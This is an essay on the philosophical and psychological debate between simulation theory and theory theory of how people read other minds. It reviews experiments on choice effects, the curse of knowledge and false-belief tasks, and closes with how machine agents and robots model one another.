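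Within these limits, Heal thinks we can know without experiments that people simulate. In her view, thinking about someone's thoughts means using thoughts with the same content, which she calls co-cognition. If I want to know what Maya will conclude on finding the basket empty, I have to work out what follows from its being empty. This would be true however the brain did it. Heal imagines a mind with two separate decision mechanisms that follow the same logic, one for real beliefs and one for imagined ones. She would count the second as simulating, though theorists who define simulation as reusing one's own mechanism would not. Because her claim doesn't depend on how the brain works, it is hard to refute with a brain scan, but we also learn little about the mechanism from it. Her account also doesn't explain how we predict what Maya will think when she is forgetful or in a bad mood.

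### Deliberate and automatic simulation

In 2006 Goldman distinguished high-level from low-level simulation. High-level simulation is imagining that is usually deliberate and conscious, and it includes the five steps above. The best evidence that imagination reuses other mechanisms comes from vision. Visualising something activates some of the brain areas used for seeing. Some patients with brain damage neglect the left half of what is in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine.

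The evidence is much thinner for decisions and beliefs, which matter more here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is little direct evidence about the mechanism behind pretend beliefs. The argument is mostly that pretend beliefs behave like real ones in inference, and that evolution is more likely to reuse a mechanism than to produce another. Tooming, in *Without pretense*, doubts that pretend beliefs are needed to explain the experimental results, and asks whether pretend desires differ from real ones.

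Low-level simulation is automatic and usually unconscious, and is triggered by seeing another person. The idea owes much to a chance discovery in Parma around 1990. Giacomo Rizzolatti's team was recording from single cells in a macaque's premotor cortex, a region that helps to plan movement. Between trials, the monkey sat still while an experimenter set out the next objects. Some of the cells that fired when the monkey grasped something also fired when it saw him do so. The team called them mirror neurons. In 1998 Goldman and Vittorio Gallese, a member of the team, suggested that these cells were part of mindreading by simulation, or an early form of it. A monkey that sees a hand reach for food goes into a state like the one behind its own reaching, which might help it recognize what the reaching is for.

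Researchers then found similar matching in people, including for emotions. In a 2003 study by Bruno Wicker and colleagues, participants in a brain scanner watched films of disgusted faces and later breathed in foul smells. The same area, the left anterior insula, responded to both.

The claim about actions has not held up well. Cells that fire while a monkey watches a hand may help the monkey understand the action, or they may fire because the monkey has already understood it. The philosopher Pierre Jacob proposes that an observer first works out the intention by other means, and that mirroring then predicts the next movement. Disabling the cells and checking whether the monkey still understands could test this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, revised in 2017, no such study was known, and the evidence from people with brain damage was inconclusive at best.

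Even good evidence of mirroring would leave part of the theory untested. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, distinguishes the mechanisms that recreate another person's state in the observer from those that use the result to attribute a state to that person. She notes that most experiments have looked for the first kind. Goldman himself had written that mirroring might not always lead to recognition.

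Goldman now rests more of his case on emotions. Huntington's disease damages the brain area that responds to disgust. Patients who have trouble feeling disgust also have trouble recognising it in other people's faces, even though they still know what disgust is. But they can recognise it from other visual cues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina, who drew attention to these patients, concludes that recognising disgust requires both simulation and theory.

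This leaves a modest role for mirroring, mainly in reading some emotions from faces, but mirroring contributes little to the five-step procedure. An observer who mirrors a face adopts no pretend beliefs and has nothing to quarantine. Watching Maya walk may well activate the parts of the observer's brain that control walking, but the observer cannot learn from this what Maya thinks is in the box.

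### The arguments for simulation

Simulation theorists have argued from the start that their view is the more economical. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of predicting what someone will do on losing a credit card. A theory theorist would need roughly this principle: if a person believes that something bad will happen unless she takes a certain step, wants to prevent it, and doesn't believe that the step will lead to something worse, then, other things equal, she will probably take it. A simulator just asks what she herself would do. Her own thinking already follows such principles, so she doesn't also need to know them as laws about other people.

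Stich and Nichols reply that this overlooks what a simulator needs, which is some way of disconnecting her decision mechanism, supplying it with pretend inputs and reading its output as a prediction. A theorist needs the store of laws, but she can apply them with the reasoning she already uses for physical objects, since nobody can simulate those objects in this sense. Each account therefore reuses one existing component and has to add another. They think nobody can settle the matter without working models of both, and that seems right.

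Simulation theorists also point out that we often seem to notice ourselves simulating. Chess players report picturing the board from the other side and deciding what to do as if they were the opponent. Stich and Nichols reply that vivid imagining can accompany the use of stored knowledge as well as simulation. When asked how many windows their house has, most people imagine walking from room to room and counting, yet the answer can only come from what they have stored about the house.

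Goldman's best-known example comes from *The simulation heuristic*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1982). Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport for different flights scheduled to leave at the same time. They get stuck in traffic and arrive thirty minutes after that time. Mr Crane learns that his plane left on time, and Mr Tees that his left only five minutes ago. When students were asked who would be more upset, 96% chose Mr Tees.

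Goldman thought it implausible that nearly everybody holds a theory with a law to cover this. He thought it more likely that they imagined themselves in each man's place. The example is clever because the basic theory of belief and desire doesn't distinguish between the two men, who both wanted to catch a plane, expected on the way to miss it, and missed it.

A theory theorist can get the answer by adding one generalisation, that people mind a near miss more than a wide one, which most adults have had enough near misses to learn. Stich and Nichols also object to Goldman's use of this research, because the simulations that Kahneman and Tversky had in mind are models of how events might go. It is easier to imagine the limousine arriving five minutes sooner than thirty, but we are then imagining traffic, and we rely on what we know about traffic. A widely shared theory would produce the same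 96% agreement as a widely shared way of feeling, and the agreement doesn't show that the students were right, since Mr Tees is fictional.

The economy argument is strongest when the other person is solving a problem. I can predict that other English speakers will reject "the boys is here" by reading the sentence and finding that it sounds wrong to me. Paul Harris used predictions of this kind in 1992 to argue for simulation. If Maya is asked what 17 times 6 is, I can work it out myself and predict that she will say 102. A theory of how people judge sentences would have to repeat all of English grammar, and a theory of how they do sums would have to repeat arithmetic.

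Theory theorists cannot answer this by pointing to my tacit knowledge of grammar, because that is a theory of English, and simulation theorists deny only that I need a theory of English speakers. A better reply is that I really do the sum, so I have no pretend beliefs to quarantine. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, complain that the word "simulation" covers too many different processes to be useful. They accept that people predict others by actually doing the same task, but remain doubtful about simulation that depends on pretence. By 2003, according to Goldman, they had granted that something like simulation is the most natural way to do certain mindreading tasks.

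Doing the sum myself also tells me only what Maya will say if she gets it right. To predict that a six-year-old will forget to carry the four and answer 62, I need to know something about six-year-olds.

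## Which view does the evidence from people favour?

In 1992 Stich and Nichols proposed a test of simulation theory. If I predict what Maya will do by running my own decision mechanism on her situation, my prediction should reflect any quirk our mechanisms share, even one neither of us knows about. Similarly, I can predict that other English speakers will reject "the boys is here" without knowing why it sounds wrong. If I instead predict Maya's behaviour from stored knowledge, I will miss any quirk my knowledge leaves out.

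The two views therefore differ on cases where people behave in a way that surprises almost everyone. Someone who simulates should predict the behaviour, while someone who relies on a theory should not. Stich and Nichols argued that our predictions of each other are "cognitively penetrable", meaning that they depend on what we know about how people behave.

### The lottery tickets

Their best-known case comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996) describe it in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. A few days before the Super Bowl, Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers picked their own ticket, and others took the only one she offered. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. On average, buyers who'd had no choice asked for $1.96, and buyers who had chosen asked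 for $8.67.

Stich and Nichols described the experiment to a group of students and asked them to predict the prices. The students expected no significant difference. If they had simulated the buyers, they should have felt more attached to a ticket they had picked themselves.

A simulation theorist can explain a wrong prediction by saying either that the predictor's decision mechanism differs from the other person's or that the predictor gave their own mechanism the wrong pretend inputs. Goldman and Harris blamed the inputs. Each of Langer's buyers had experienced only one arrangement and had kept the ticket for days, while the students heard about both arrangements at once and answered within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols accepted this criticism as fair.

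So they and their colleagues ran a better version. Thirty people came in one at a time to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket for a $30 lottery. Half chose from three tickets, and the experimenter handed one to each of the others. About five minutes later he asked each person what price they would take for their ticket. Other people from the same population then watched a videotape of the procedure, in which an actor either chose a ticket or was handed one, and predicted his price. Each observer saw only one version.

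| | Ticket chosen | Ticket handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Price that Langer's buyers asked | $8.67 | $1.96 |
| Price that participants asked in the new experiment | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Price that observers predicted | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| The same, without predictions above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers had relied on a theory that doesn't cover the effect of choosing. The observers had seen everything the participants saw, so it was hard to say which input they lacked.

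But the difference they failed to predict may not be real. A team led by Anton Kühberger, which included Josef Perner, failed in four attempts to reproduce it. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that this didn't matter. They suggested that Americans might be more prone to the effect than Austrians. They also argued that the participants in their own experiment had asked for more when they chose, and that people who watched the procedure should have predicted this, whatever caused it.

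That reply works only if the difference was not due to chance. A simulator predicts what people tend to do in a situation. Selling prices vary widely from person to person, and the 15 people who chose a ticket may have happened to include several who wanted a lot of money. If so, nobody could have learned this by watching an actor on a tape.

More recent evidence makes the effect look doubtful. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred, unless it actually improved their chances. A selling price could still depend on something else, such as the regret people expect to feel if they give up a winning ticket they picked. Klusowski and colleagues also point out that people who are told that three tickets are equally likely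 to win may not believe it. Someone who thinks the middle ticket is luckier will take it if she can, and will then want more for it. An observer who doesn't know about her belief will leave it out of the simulation and get her price wrong, even if the simulation works perfectly.

### Mugs, nightgowns and grammar

The lottery case therefore no longer counts for much against simulation, but Nichols and colleagues also describe a better one. It uses the endowment effect, the easily reproduced tendency to value an object more once one owns it. In a 1995 experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, students examined a mug with their university's logo. About half of them imagined owning the mug and predicted how much money they would trade it for. Then everyone received a mug and decided how much they would actually trade it for. In one group, the students predicted an average of $3.73 but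 then required $5.40. Students who hadn't made a prediction required $6.46.

Differences between minds can't explain this error, because each student was predicting her own behaviour. The inputs were also simple. Nichols and colleagues argue that if people can't pretend to own a mug they have just examined, it is a mystery how they predict each other as well as they do.

A simulation theorist can answer that pretending to own a mug doesn't produce the attachment that comes with owning one. The direction of the error also fits simulation theory. People without a mug underestimated the price an owner would ask, as they would if their own indifference had affected the simulation. So the result can count against simulation theory, because people failed to reproduce a quirk in how owners behave, or for it, because simulators are expected to make egocentric errors. It shows that imagining a situation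 is a poor guide to some of its effects, but not whether people were simulating or applying a theory.

In another of Stich and Nichols's examples, shoppers rated identical garments, such as nightgowns. They strongly preferred those on the right, and when asked about position, virtually all denied that it had made any difference. Few people who hear about the set-up expect this result. But the preference may depend on actually looking at the garments, and people who only hear about the set-up have to imagine them.

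Heal would set such cases aside, because she limits simulation to thoughts that follow rationally from one another, and being on the right is no reason to prefer a nightgown. Stich and Nichols replied in 1997 that this limit is unprincipled and that anyone who thinks people simulate by feeding in pretend beliefs still has to explain the errors. The charge seems unfair to Heal, whose account has always concerned following the content of a thought. It has more force against Goldman and Gordon, because if people reuse the mechanism that makes their own decisions, they also reuse the parts that aren't rational.

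The observers in the lottery experiment also had to predict which of the 15 sentences the actor would call grammatical. They were right 84% of the time, scored against the answers the researchers thought correct. So the same people, watching the same tape, did well at a task they could do by judging the sentences themselves.

### Saxe's argument from error

Rebecca Saxe generalised the case in her 2005 paper *Against simulation*. She argued that if people understood others by using their own minds to simulate them, their mistakes should come from differences between minds or from missing facts. Instead, many of their mistakes follow patterns that a false theory of the mind would produce. For example, people overrate how rational others are.

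An experiment by Lee Ross and his colleagues, which Stich and Nichols had already used, illustrates this error. The experimenters convinced participants that they were very good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that the evidence for this was phony. The participants went on believing that they had the talent, although most people expect someone in that position to drop the belief at once. Social psychologists had relied on the same expectation for a generation, routinely deceiving participants and assuming that an explanation afterwards would undo any harm. People who watched the whole procedure also went on believing that the participants had the talent, so the observers evidently had the same tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was phony.

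Children make errors that are harder to attribute to missing facts. In a 1988 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and his colleagues, a child and another person looked into a container and agreed that it held only one kind of sweet. The experimenter moved one sweet into an opaque bag where the other person couldn't see, but told her that he had done so, so she could easily work out what was in the bag. Four-year-olds draw this inference for themselves, yet most said that the other person didn't know what was in the bag.

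These children had all the information they needed, and their own reasoning would have given them the right answer. They also knew what was in the bag, so their error was not egocentric. They seem to have relied on an incomplete theory that people know only what they have seen. Six-year-olds mostly got it right, as they would if they had learned that people can also find things out by inference.

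Goldman and the psychologist Natalie Sebanz replied to Saxe in the same year. Simulation theorists had always allowed for wrong inputs and some use of stored knowledge, and Goldman and Sebanz cited different errors, egocentric ones, as evidence that people simulate. The psychologist Jason Mitchell objected that Saxe had posed a false choice. People may simulate in some cases and theorise in others, so an error that comes from a theory shows only that they were not simulating at the time. He suggested that people might mainly simulate others who are similar to themselves.

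Mitchell's objection seems logically sound. The results from Wimmer's four-year-olds are good evidence that children sometimes apply a rule about knowledge, but not that they never simulate. Simulation theorists can also test Mitchell's suggestion about similar people, and researchers have since done so with a dog.

### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the most studied of the egocentric errors that simulation theorists expect. Knowing a fact distorts a person's estimate of what an uninformed person thinks. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes an experiment about a historical war between the British and the Gurkhas. Participants who had learned that the war ended in a stalemate thought other people would be more likely to predict that outcome. The bias persists when researchers warn people about it or pay them to avoid it.

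That experiment concerned guesses about history. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for the same bias in adults' reasoning about false beliefs, using a version of the Sally-Anne task with four containers:

1. Vicki puts her violin in the blue container and leaves the room.
2. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container.
3. Denise then rearranges the containers, so that the red one now stands where the blue one was.
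4. Vicki comes back, and the participant gives the percentage chance that she will look first in each container.

Vicki believes that the violin is in the blue container, regardless of what the participant knows. Participants were in three groups of about 50 people each. One group read that Denise had moved the violin to the red container, another that she had moved it to the purple one, and the third only that she had moved it to "another container".

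People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there first, compared with 23% among those who didn't know where it was. They also gave her a lower chance of looking in the blue container, 59% instead of 71%. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge distorts their answers only when they can find some reason for the uninformed person to act in line with it. Here, the reason was that the red container stood in the blue container's old spot.

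Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with 3,074 people in total. The largest of the seven had about 300 people in each group and varied the order of the containers.

| What participants knew | Chance of red, Birch and Bloom | Chance of red, largest repetition |
|---|---|---|
| The violin is in "another container" | 23% | 17% |
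| The violin is in the purple container | 19% | 16% |
| The violin is in the red container | 34% | 22% |

Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. On this measure, the effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container was 0.47 in the original study and 0.20 across the seven repetitions. If the effect is 0.20 and we pick one person from each group at random, the one who knew will give the higher rating only about 56% of the time. A researcher would need 394 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

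Two other findings make the bias harder to interpret. Across all seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the red container did not rate the blue container significantly lower than people who didn't know where the violin was. In one experiment, a fourth group read that Denise had rearranged the containers but nothing about her moving the violin. They gave the red container 29%, against 22% in the group who read that the violin was in "another container". The fourth group hadn't been told that the violin was in the red container, so something else must have raised their ratings.

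Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, suspected that participants in the larger study had found it hard to identify with Vicki. An earlier German experiment had found the bias when the character was German but not when she was Turkish. Farrar and Ostojić gave some participants a character like themselves, others a character with a West African name, and others a dog. In their first experiment, knowledge of a ball's location raised the rating of that container from 26% to 39% for the similar character, and from 31% to 45% for the dog.

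Participants might have thought that the dog could smell the ball, so Farrar and Ostojić redesigned the task to rule this out and ran two more experiments. When they combined all three experiments, they found the bias for every kind of character and no sign that it depended on how similar the character was to the participant. This is awkward for anyone who explains the curse of knowledge by simulation and also thinks that people simulate mainly those who are like them. Either people simulate dogs as readily as they simulate other people, or the bias comes from something other than simulation.

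The effect on young children is much larger. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six, also with four containers. Sometimes the children learned where the second character had moved the object, and sometimes only that he had moved it. Three-year-olds had an estimated 26% chance of passing when they knew the new place, about what guessing would give, and a 58% chance when they didn't. For older children the chance was between 50% and 60% either way. Children who failed when they knew the new place chose that place 80% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

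Ghrear and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds understand false beliefs about as well as six-year-olds do, and fail the usual task because they can't set aside what they know. But children may be able to pass the easier version, in which nobody says where the ball went, without thinking about what Sally believes. The original container is the only one they know has held the ball, so they can pass by naming the last place they know it was.

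### How a theory theorist explains the same errors

Even a large and reliable curse of knowledge would not settle the dispute, because theory theorists can explain it too. Stich and Nichols pointed out in 1992 that children probably acquire a theory of mind a piece at a time. A three-year-old may have learned how beliefs and desires lead to action, but not how people come to have their beliefs. Until she does, she may assume that everyone believes what is true. If so, she will be using a theory when she says that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the cupboard.

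They also noticed that the three-year-old's mistake is only partly egocentric. She doesn't want the chocolate herself, yet she predicts that Maxi will go and get it. If she is simulating, she has adopted his desire but not his belief. Simulation theorists can say that children learn to pretend desires before beliefs, but their theory doesn't require this order.

Leslie's version of theory theory makes a similar assumption about true beliefs and adds a mechanism for suppressing it. If suppression takes effort, adults should sometimes fail at it, especially when the true answer is vivid or plausible. Simulation theorists say almost exactly the same about quarantine. In Leslie's account, a person fails to suppress a belief she attributes to Vicki by default, while in the simulation account she fails to keep her own belief out of her simulation of Vicki. Both failures raise her estimate of the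 chance that Vicki will look in the red container.

Some results fit neither account very well. In a 2003 experiment by Birch and Bloom, which Ghrear and colleagues describe in their 2016 review, a puppet called Percy had seen what was inside some toys but not others. Children who knew what was inside overestimated what Percy knew, but those who didn't know did not overestimate his ignorance. A child who simply assumes Percy is in her own position should make both mistakes. Leslie's default fits these results somewhat better, because a child who doesn't know what is in the toy has no true belief about it to attribute to him.

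In other experiments, researchers taught children the answers to factual questions and asked how many of their friends would know those answers. The children overestimated the number when the answers were familiar to them, but not when the answers were unfamiliar. If they overestimated simply because people can't keep their own knowledge out of their judgments about others, any new knowledge should have the same effect. Ghrear and colleagues think that people notice how easily an answer comes to mind and wrongly infer that it is obvious to everyone. This could happen whichever method people use to attribute beliefs.

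Weak self-control isn't the full explanation either. In a 2007 study, three- to five-year-olds who were more prone to hindsight bias also did worse on false-belief tasks, even after the researchers allowed for age, language and the ability to hold back a response. The curse of knowledge is therefore better evidence about what makes it difficult to attribute mental states than about how people do it.

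### Patients and brain scans

Since errors fit both accounts, researchers have looked for people who lack something that one method requires. A simulator who cannot feel an emotion should have trouble recognising it in others, while someone who uses a theory could still rely on what she knows about the emotion. In 2005 Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases in which people who had lost the capacity for an emotion were also worse at recognising it in faces. The patients with Huntington's disease who have trouble with disgust fit the same pattern.

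This is the best evidence from patients for simulation, but it concerns only emotions in faces, whereas an observer would need pretend beliefs to predict where Vicki will look.

Goldman and Gordon once hoped that autism would provide evidence about pretend beliefs. Autistic children rarely engage in pretend play and often fail the Sally-Anne task, which makes sense if both require pretend inputs. But an impairment in the module Leslie proposes would also explain both difficulties, because on his account children need it both to pretend and to understand belief. Ordinary development also creates a problem for Goldman and Gordon, because most children pretend by two and a half, long before they can say where Maxi will look. If they can already supply pretend inputs, it is unclear why they don't do so for Maxi.

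On the other side, a 2009 study by Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Saxe tested adults blind from birth, who have no visual experience of their own to reuse in simulating someone else's. In a brain scanner, the participants listened to stories, including some about characters who came to believe something by seeing or hearing it. The brain regions that sighted people use to think about beliefs, including the right temporo-parietal junction, responded in much the same way in blind people, even when the character's belief came from sight.

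So people can understand what others learn by seeing without being able to recreate the experience, presumably because they have learned facts about sight from other people. A simulation theorist can accept this and still hold that people use simulation to predict what someone will do. If a blind listener knows that Maya has seen oranges in the box, she can pretend to believe that the box holds oranges and decide what to do next, without forming an image of an orange. The study is evidence against the idea that people always understand an experience by reliving it. But it doesn't show how they get from a belief to a prediction, and either simulation or a theory could produce similar activity in the same region.

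### Do we have to choose?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists now think that people use both simulation and theory, but the evidence doesn't yet establish what each contributes. Nichols and Stich, who had argued hard against simulation, defended a mixture in their 2003 book *Mindreading*. They accept that people predict one another's inferences by using their own ability to reason. In an example from their earlier work, Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and has just learned that Maria is Italian. I can predict what he will say about Maria and pasta by drawing the conclusion myself and attributing it to him. For much of the rest of mindreading, such as working out what Sven wants, Nichols and Stich think people rely on stored information.

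In his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, Goldman also defends a mixture, but he gives simulation the main role. Goldman, Nichols and Stich can agree about Sven, so their remaining dispute is mostly about decisions and about how people work out which beliefs and desires to start from.

The evidence fits Nichols and Stich's division somewhat better. People predict others well when they can solve the other person's problem themselves, as with grammar, but badly when the outcome depends on a psychological effect they haven't heard of, such as the persistence of discredited beliefs. Wimmer's four-year-olds made mistakes about how people come to know things, which is where Nichols and Stich would expect people to depend on a theory. The students who underpriced their mugs also fit this division, but they fit Goldman's account too, because his simulators can fail to imagine what ownership feels like.

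The weakness of a mixed theory is that it can explain almost any result. Its defenders can say that people simulated when they predict someone correctly, and that they used a theory when they miss a quirk. To avoid this, defenders have to specify in advance which method people will use for which task. Mitchell's suggestion about similar people did so, but the experiments with the dog didn't support it. Nichols and Stich's claim about inferences is also specific enough to test.

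The psychologist Ian Apperly argued in 2008 that the contrast doesn't help researchers design experiments, because both theories are flexible enough to fit most behavioural results and most brain scans. He recommended studying ordinary mental processes instead, for example by asking how much memory and self-control a task demands. Stich and Nichols had reached a related conclusion in 1997, when their complaint about the word "simulation" led them to say that asking which side wins isn't useful.

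The research on the curse of knowledge supports Apperly. Ghrear and her colleagues learned more by changing what children knew about the ball than they would have by asking whether the children had a theory. But his complaint applies less to the shared-quirks argument, which does lead to different predictions when researchers can find a quirk that is well established, little known, and still present when people only imagine the situation. The lottery ticket, mug and nightgown cases each fail at least one of these conditions.

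The philosopher Shaun Gallagher rejects the assumption, shared by both theories, that other people's minds are hidden and we have to work out what is in them. According to his interaction theory, we mostly see what people intend and feel in their faces, gestures and movements, and we respond without inference or simulation. Babies do this in their first year, when they exchange looks and sounds with a parent and later attend to objects together. For more complicated cases, Gallagher thinks we rely on stories, because years of hearing about characters and their reasons give us a sense of what someone might be trying to do.

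Gallagher also doubts that simulation could work, given how much people differ. If I project my own reaction onto you, he argues, I understand only myself in your situation. Simulation theorists reply that people see and reason in similar ways, and that people do make the egocentric errors his objection implies.

Interaction theory is most convincing about people who are face to face. A child who hears about Sally and her marble has only a story, with no face to read and nobody to respond to. Her familiarity with similar stories may be enough for her to expect that Sally will be surprised. But she still has to work out from what Sally saw which container Sally will open, and Gallagher's account doesn't explain how she does this.

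## What errors would each method produce in a machine?

Engineers can change how a machine makes its own decisions and then check whether its predictions about others change too. Psychologists cannot do this with people, so experiments on machines might distinguish the two views where experiments on people have not. But some philosophers think that simulating someone is just a way of using a theory. If they are right, the two methods are really one and cannot produce different errors.

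### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Dennett's objection about the suspension bridge was an early version of this worry. A later version is harder to answer, because it starts from an account of what it is to know a theory tacitly. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, defends the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A person tacitly knows a theory if the causal structure inside her matches the theory's logical structure, so that a separate part of her does the work of each principle.
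2. A simulation succeeds if the simulator's decision mechanism goes through the same steps as the other person's.
3. A correct theory of how people decide would also go through those steps, so the simulator's mechanism matches it.
4. What goes into the simulation and what comes out are both thoughts about the other person's mental states, so the theory in question is a theory of minds.
5. The simulator therefore tacitly knows a theory of minds, and she uses it whenever she simulates.

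The first premise uses an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed and Davies developed. Davies's example is reading aloud. Someone who pronounces the first letter of "dancer" and "doctor" the same way may have memorised each word separately, or a single state inside her may be responsible for every word that begins with d. If there is such a state, she tacitly knows the rule for pronouncing an initial d, and damage to the state should affect all those words at once.

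Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, shows how little this account requires. If you could disconnect your heart and run it on pretend inputs, you could use it to predict other people's heart rates. Asked about someone who has climbed three flights of stairs, you would feed in the climb and read off 120 beats a minute. The size of your heart and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a whole group of answers, much as an axiom would. So the account implies that you would have a tacit theory of hearts just because you have a heart you can experiment on. Heal adds that this theory is better than the usual kind, because you can't forget part of it and it is bound to be true if other people's hearts are like yours.

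Davies and Stone (2001), in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, reply that the theory in the decision mechanism isn't about minds. To adapt their example, suppose Vincent knows that Yvonne thinks her keys are in the car or at work, and that she thinks they aren't at work. He adopts these thoughts, concludes that the keys are in the car, and attributes this conclusion to Yvonne. To reach it he needs only the rule of logic that if one of two things is true and it isn't the second, it must be the first, not the principle that people usually reason this way. Vincent does need Jackson's assumption that people are alike, but only before and after he reasons about the keys, and many simulation theorists accept that he does.

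Robins answers that this works only for beliefs. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo and believes that she will go if it is sunny. Vincent should predict that she will go if she believes that it is sunny, but not if she only wants it to be sunny. He therefore has to keep track of which pretend inputs are beliefs and which are desires, so Robins concludes that Vincent's simulation is about mental states after all. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) makes a similar distinction. It finds little risk of collapse when people simulate reasoning about what is true, but a great risk when they simulate decisions, if Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire.

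Robins's answer seems hasty, because a mechanism can treat beliefs and desires differently without containing any information about them. A thermostat must treat the set temperature differently from the measured temperature to work, but it contains no theory of thermostats.

Heal raised a better objection when Davies proposed an earlier version of his reply. Vincent starts with one thought about Yvonne and ends with another, and whatever takes him from the first to the second helps explain how he understands her, even if he thinks about keys in between. If tacit knowledge is defined this broadly, the argument probably succeeds, and a simulator does have a theory.

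But the argument doesn't show where the theory is stored, and Stich and Nichols count a theory as evidence against simulation only if people store it outside their own decision mechanism. Davies points out that, oddly, theory theorists may then have to defend the idea that we have two copies of the same theory, one for making decisions and one for interpreting other people. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on whether we interpret others with our own mind or with a second copy of it.

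In a machine, it matters whether the system predicts others with its own mind or with a copy. Suppose Vincent carries a spare mind that he copied from his own last year, and that he has since become afraid of crowds. If he uses his own mind to predict what Yvonne will do on Saturday, he will now expect her to avoid the zoo, unless he remembers to allow for his fear. If he uses the spare, he will still expect her to go. It is therefore useful to ask whether the mechanism that produces a system's own choices also produces its attributions. An engineer can find out by altering the mechanism and checking whether the attributions change too. In people, we have to rely on alterations caused by conditions such as Huntington's disease.

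The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that this kind of reuse is what makes something a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with Rosanna, an imaginary super-reasoner who works out what a yellow banana looks like from her detailed knowledge of vision. Even if her mental image is accurate, she hasn't simulated seeing a banana, because she didn't use her visual system to produce the image.

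Goldman replied that reusing a mechanism is not enough for simulation. If I picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at a banana, I am reusing the kind of mechanism she is using, but I am not simulating her experience. A language model uses the same network to translate French, add numbers and answer questions about Sally, so the fact that it uses one network for its own choices and its predictions about others does not show that it simulates them. To simulate Sally, the network would also have to be in a similar state when it predicts her choice as when it makes that choice from her position.

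### Agents built on each view

AI researchers have their own version of simulation, called simulative reasoning. Barnden describes it as strongly related to the philosophers' theory in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*. Few teams have built one version of an agent on theory theory and another on simulation theory, then compared the results. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) did so in *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, for the virtual characters in training programs for firefighting and crisis management. These characters behave more sensibly and explain themselves better if they take into account what the other players seem to know and intend.

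In 2012, Harbers and colleagues compared agents built on each design with agents that had no theory of mind. They favoured the agents with a theory of mind. Of the two designs, they preferred simulation, which they found had advantages for developers.

Simulation can save a developer work. If she has written rules for how a virtual firefighter puts out fires, the character can use the same rules to predict what other firefighters will do. If she builds the character on a theory instead, she has to write the rules again as facts about firefighters, and change both versions whenever the procedure changes. But simulation doesn't save her work when the character has to predict a panicking resident, who follows no procedure. Its convenience also doesn't show that simulating agents predict people more accurately.

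The roboticist Alan Winfield has built robots that try out their actions in an internal simulator before they move. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, the simulator contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot's body and an exact copy of its controller, the program that selects its actions. Every half second, the robot typically simulates ten seconds of each of 30 possible actions, so the simulator has to run 600 times faster than real time.

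Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes two ways for such a robot to predict others. It can run the whole procedure again as if it were the other robot, which is pure simulation. Or it can use a simple theory, for example that things keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction unless something is in their way.

In his corridor experiment, the robot simulated itself but used the theory to predict the five simpler robots it had to get past. Those robots stood in for people and did little more than avoid obstacles. The robot travelled slightly further than one without the simulator, but the chance of another robot coming too close fell to zero. The theory was good enough because it was roughly true of the other five.

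It was less true when two robots with simulators approached each other. Each expected the other to keep going straight. In four of five runs they passed without trouble, usually because one turned first. In the other run, both turned at once into each other's path, and they briefly kept blocking each other, as two strangers on a pavement sometimes do, before they got past.

This is almost the reverse of an egocentric error, because each robot could plan but its theory of the other robot left out planning. Pure simulation would have included planning but required more computation. To predict a robot that is also predicting it, a robot would have to test the other's 30 actions for each of its own 30, adding 900 trials. The imagined robot would also be running a simulator, so the designer has to limit the number of nested simulations. The robots may still misjudge each other whatever limit she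 chooses.

A theory is easier to adjust for one individual than a simulation is. In another of Winfield's experiments, a robot watched for people heading into danger, with a second robot playing the person. When the first robot called out "danger!" and heard "ok, understood", it changed its record of that person from irresponsible to responsible and stopped intervening. To get the same result by simulation, the robot would have to work out what someone who had understood the warning would do, using a controller not designed for people.

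Winfield's robots cannot work out what anyone believes using either method of predicting others. Programs based on inverse planning are built to infer beliefs. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) mentions one that combines inverse planning with language models to answer questions about what a person is doing at home. Such a program can infer from an open fridge what the person believes is in it, which a robot that only extrapolates movements cannot do. But the designer has to supply the possible beliefs and goals, or find a way to generate them.

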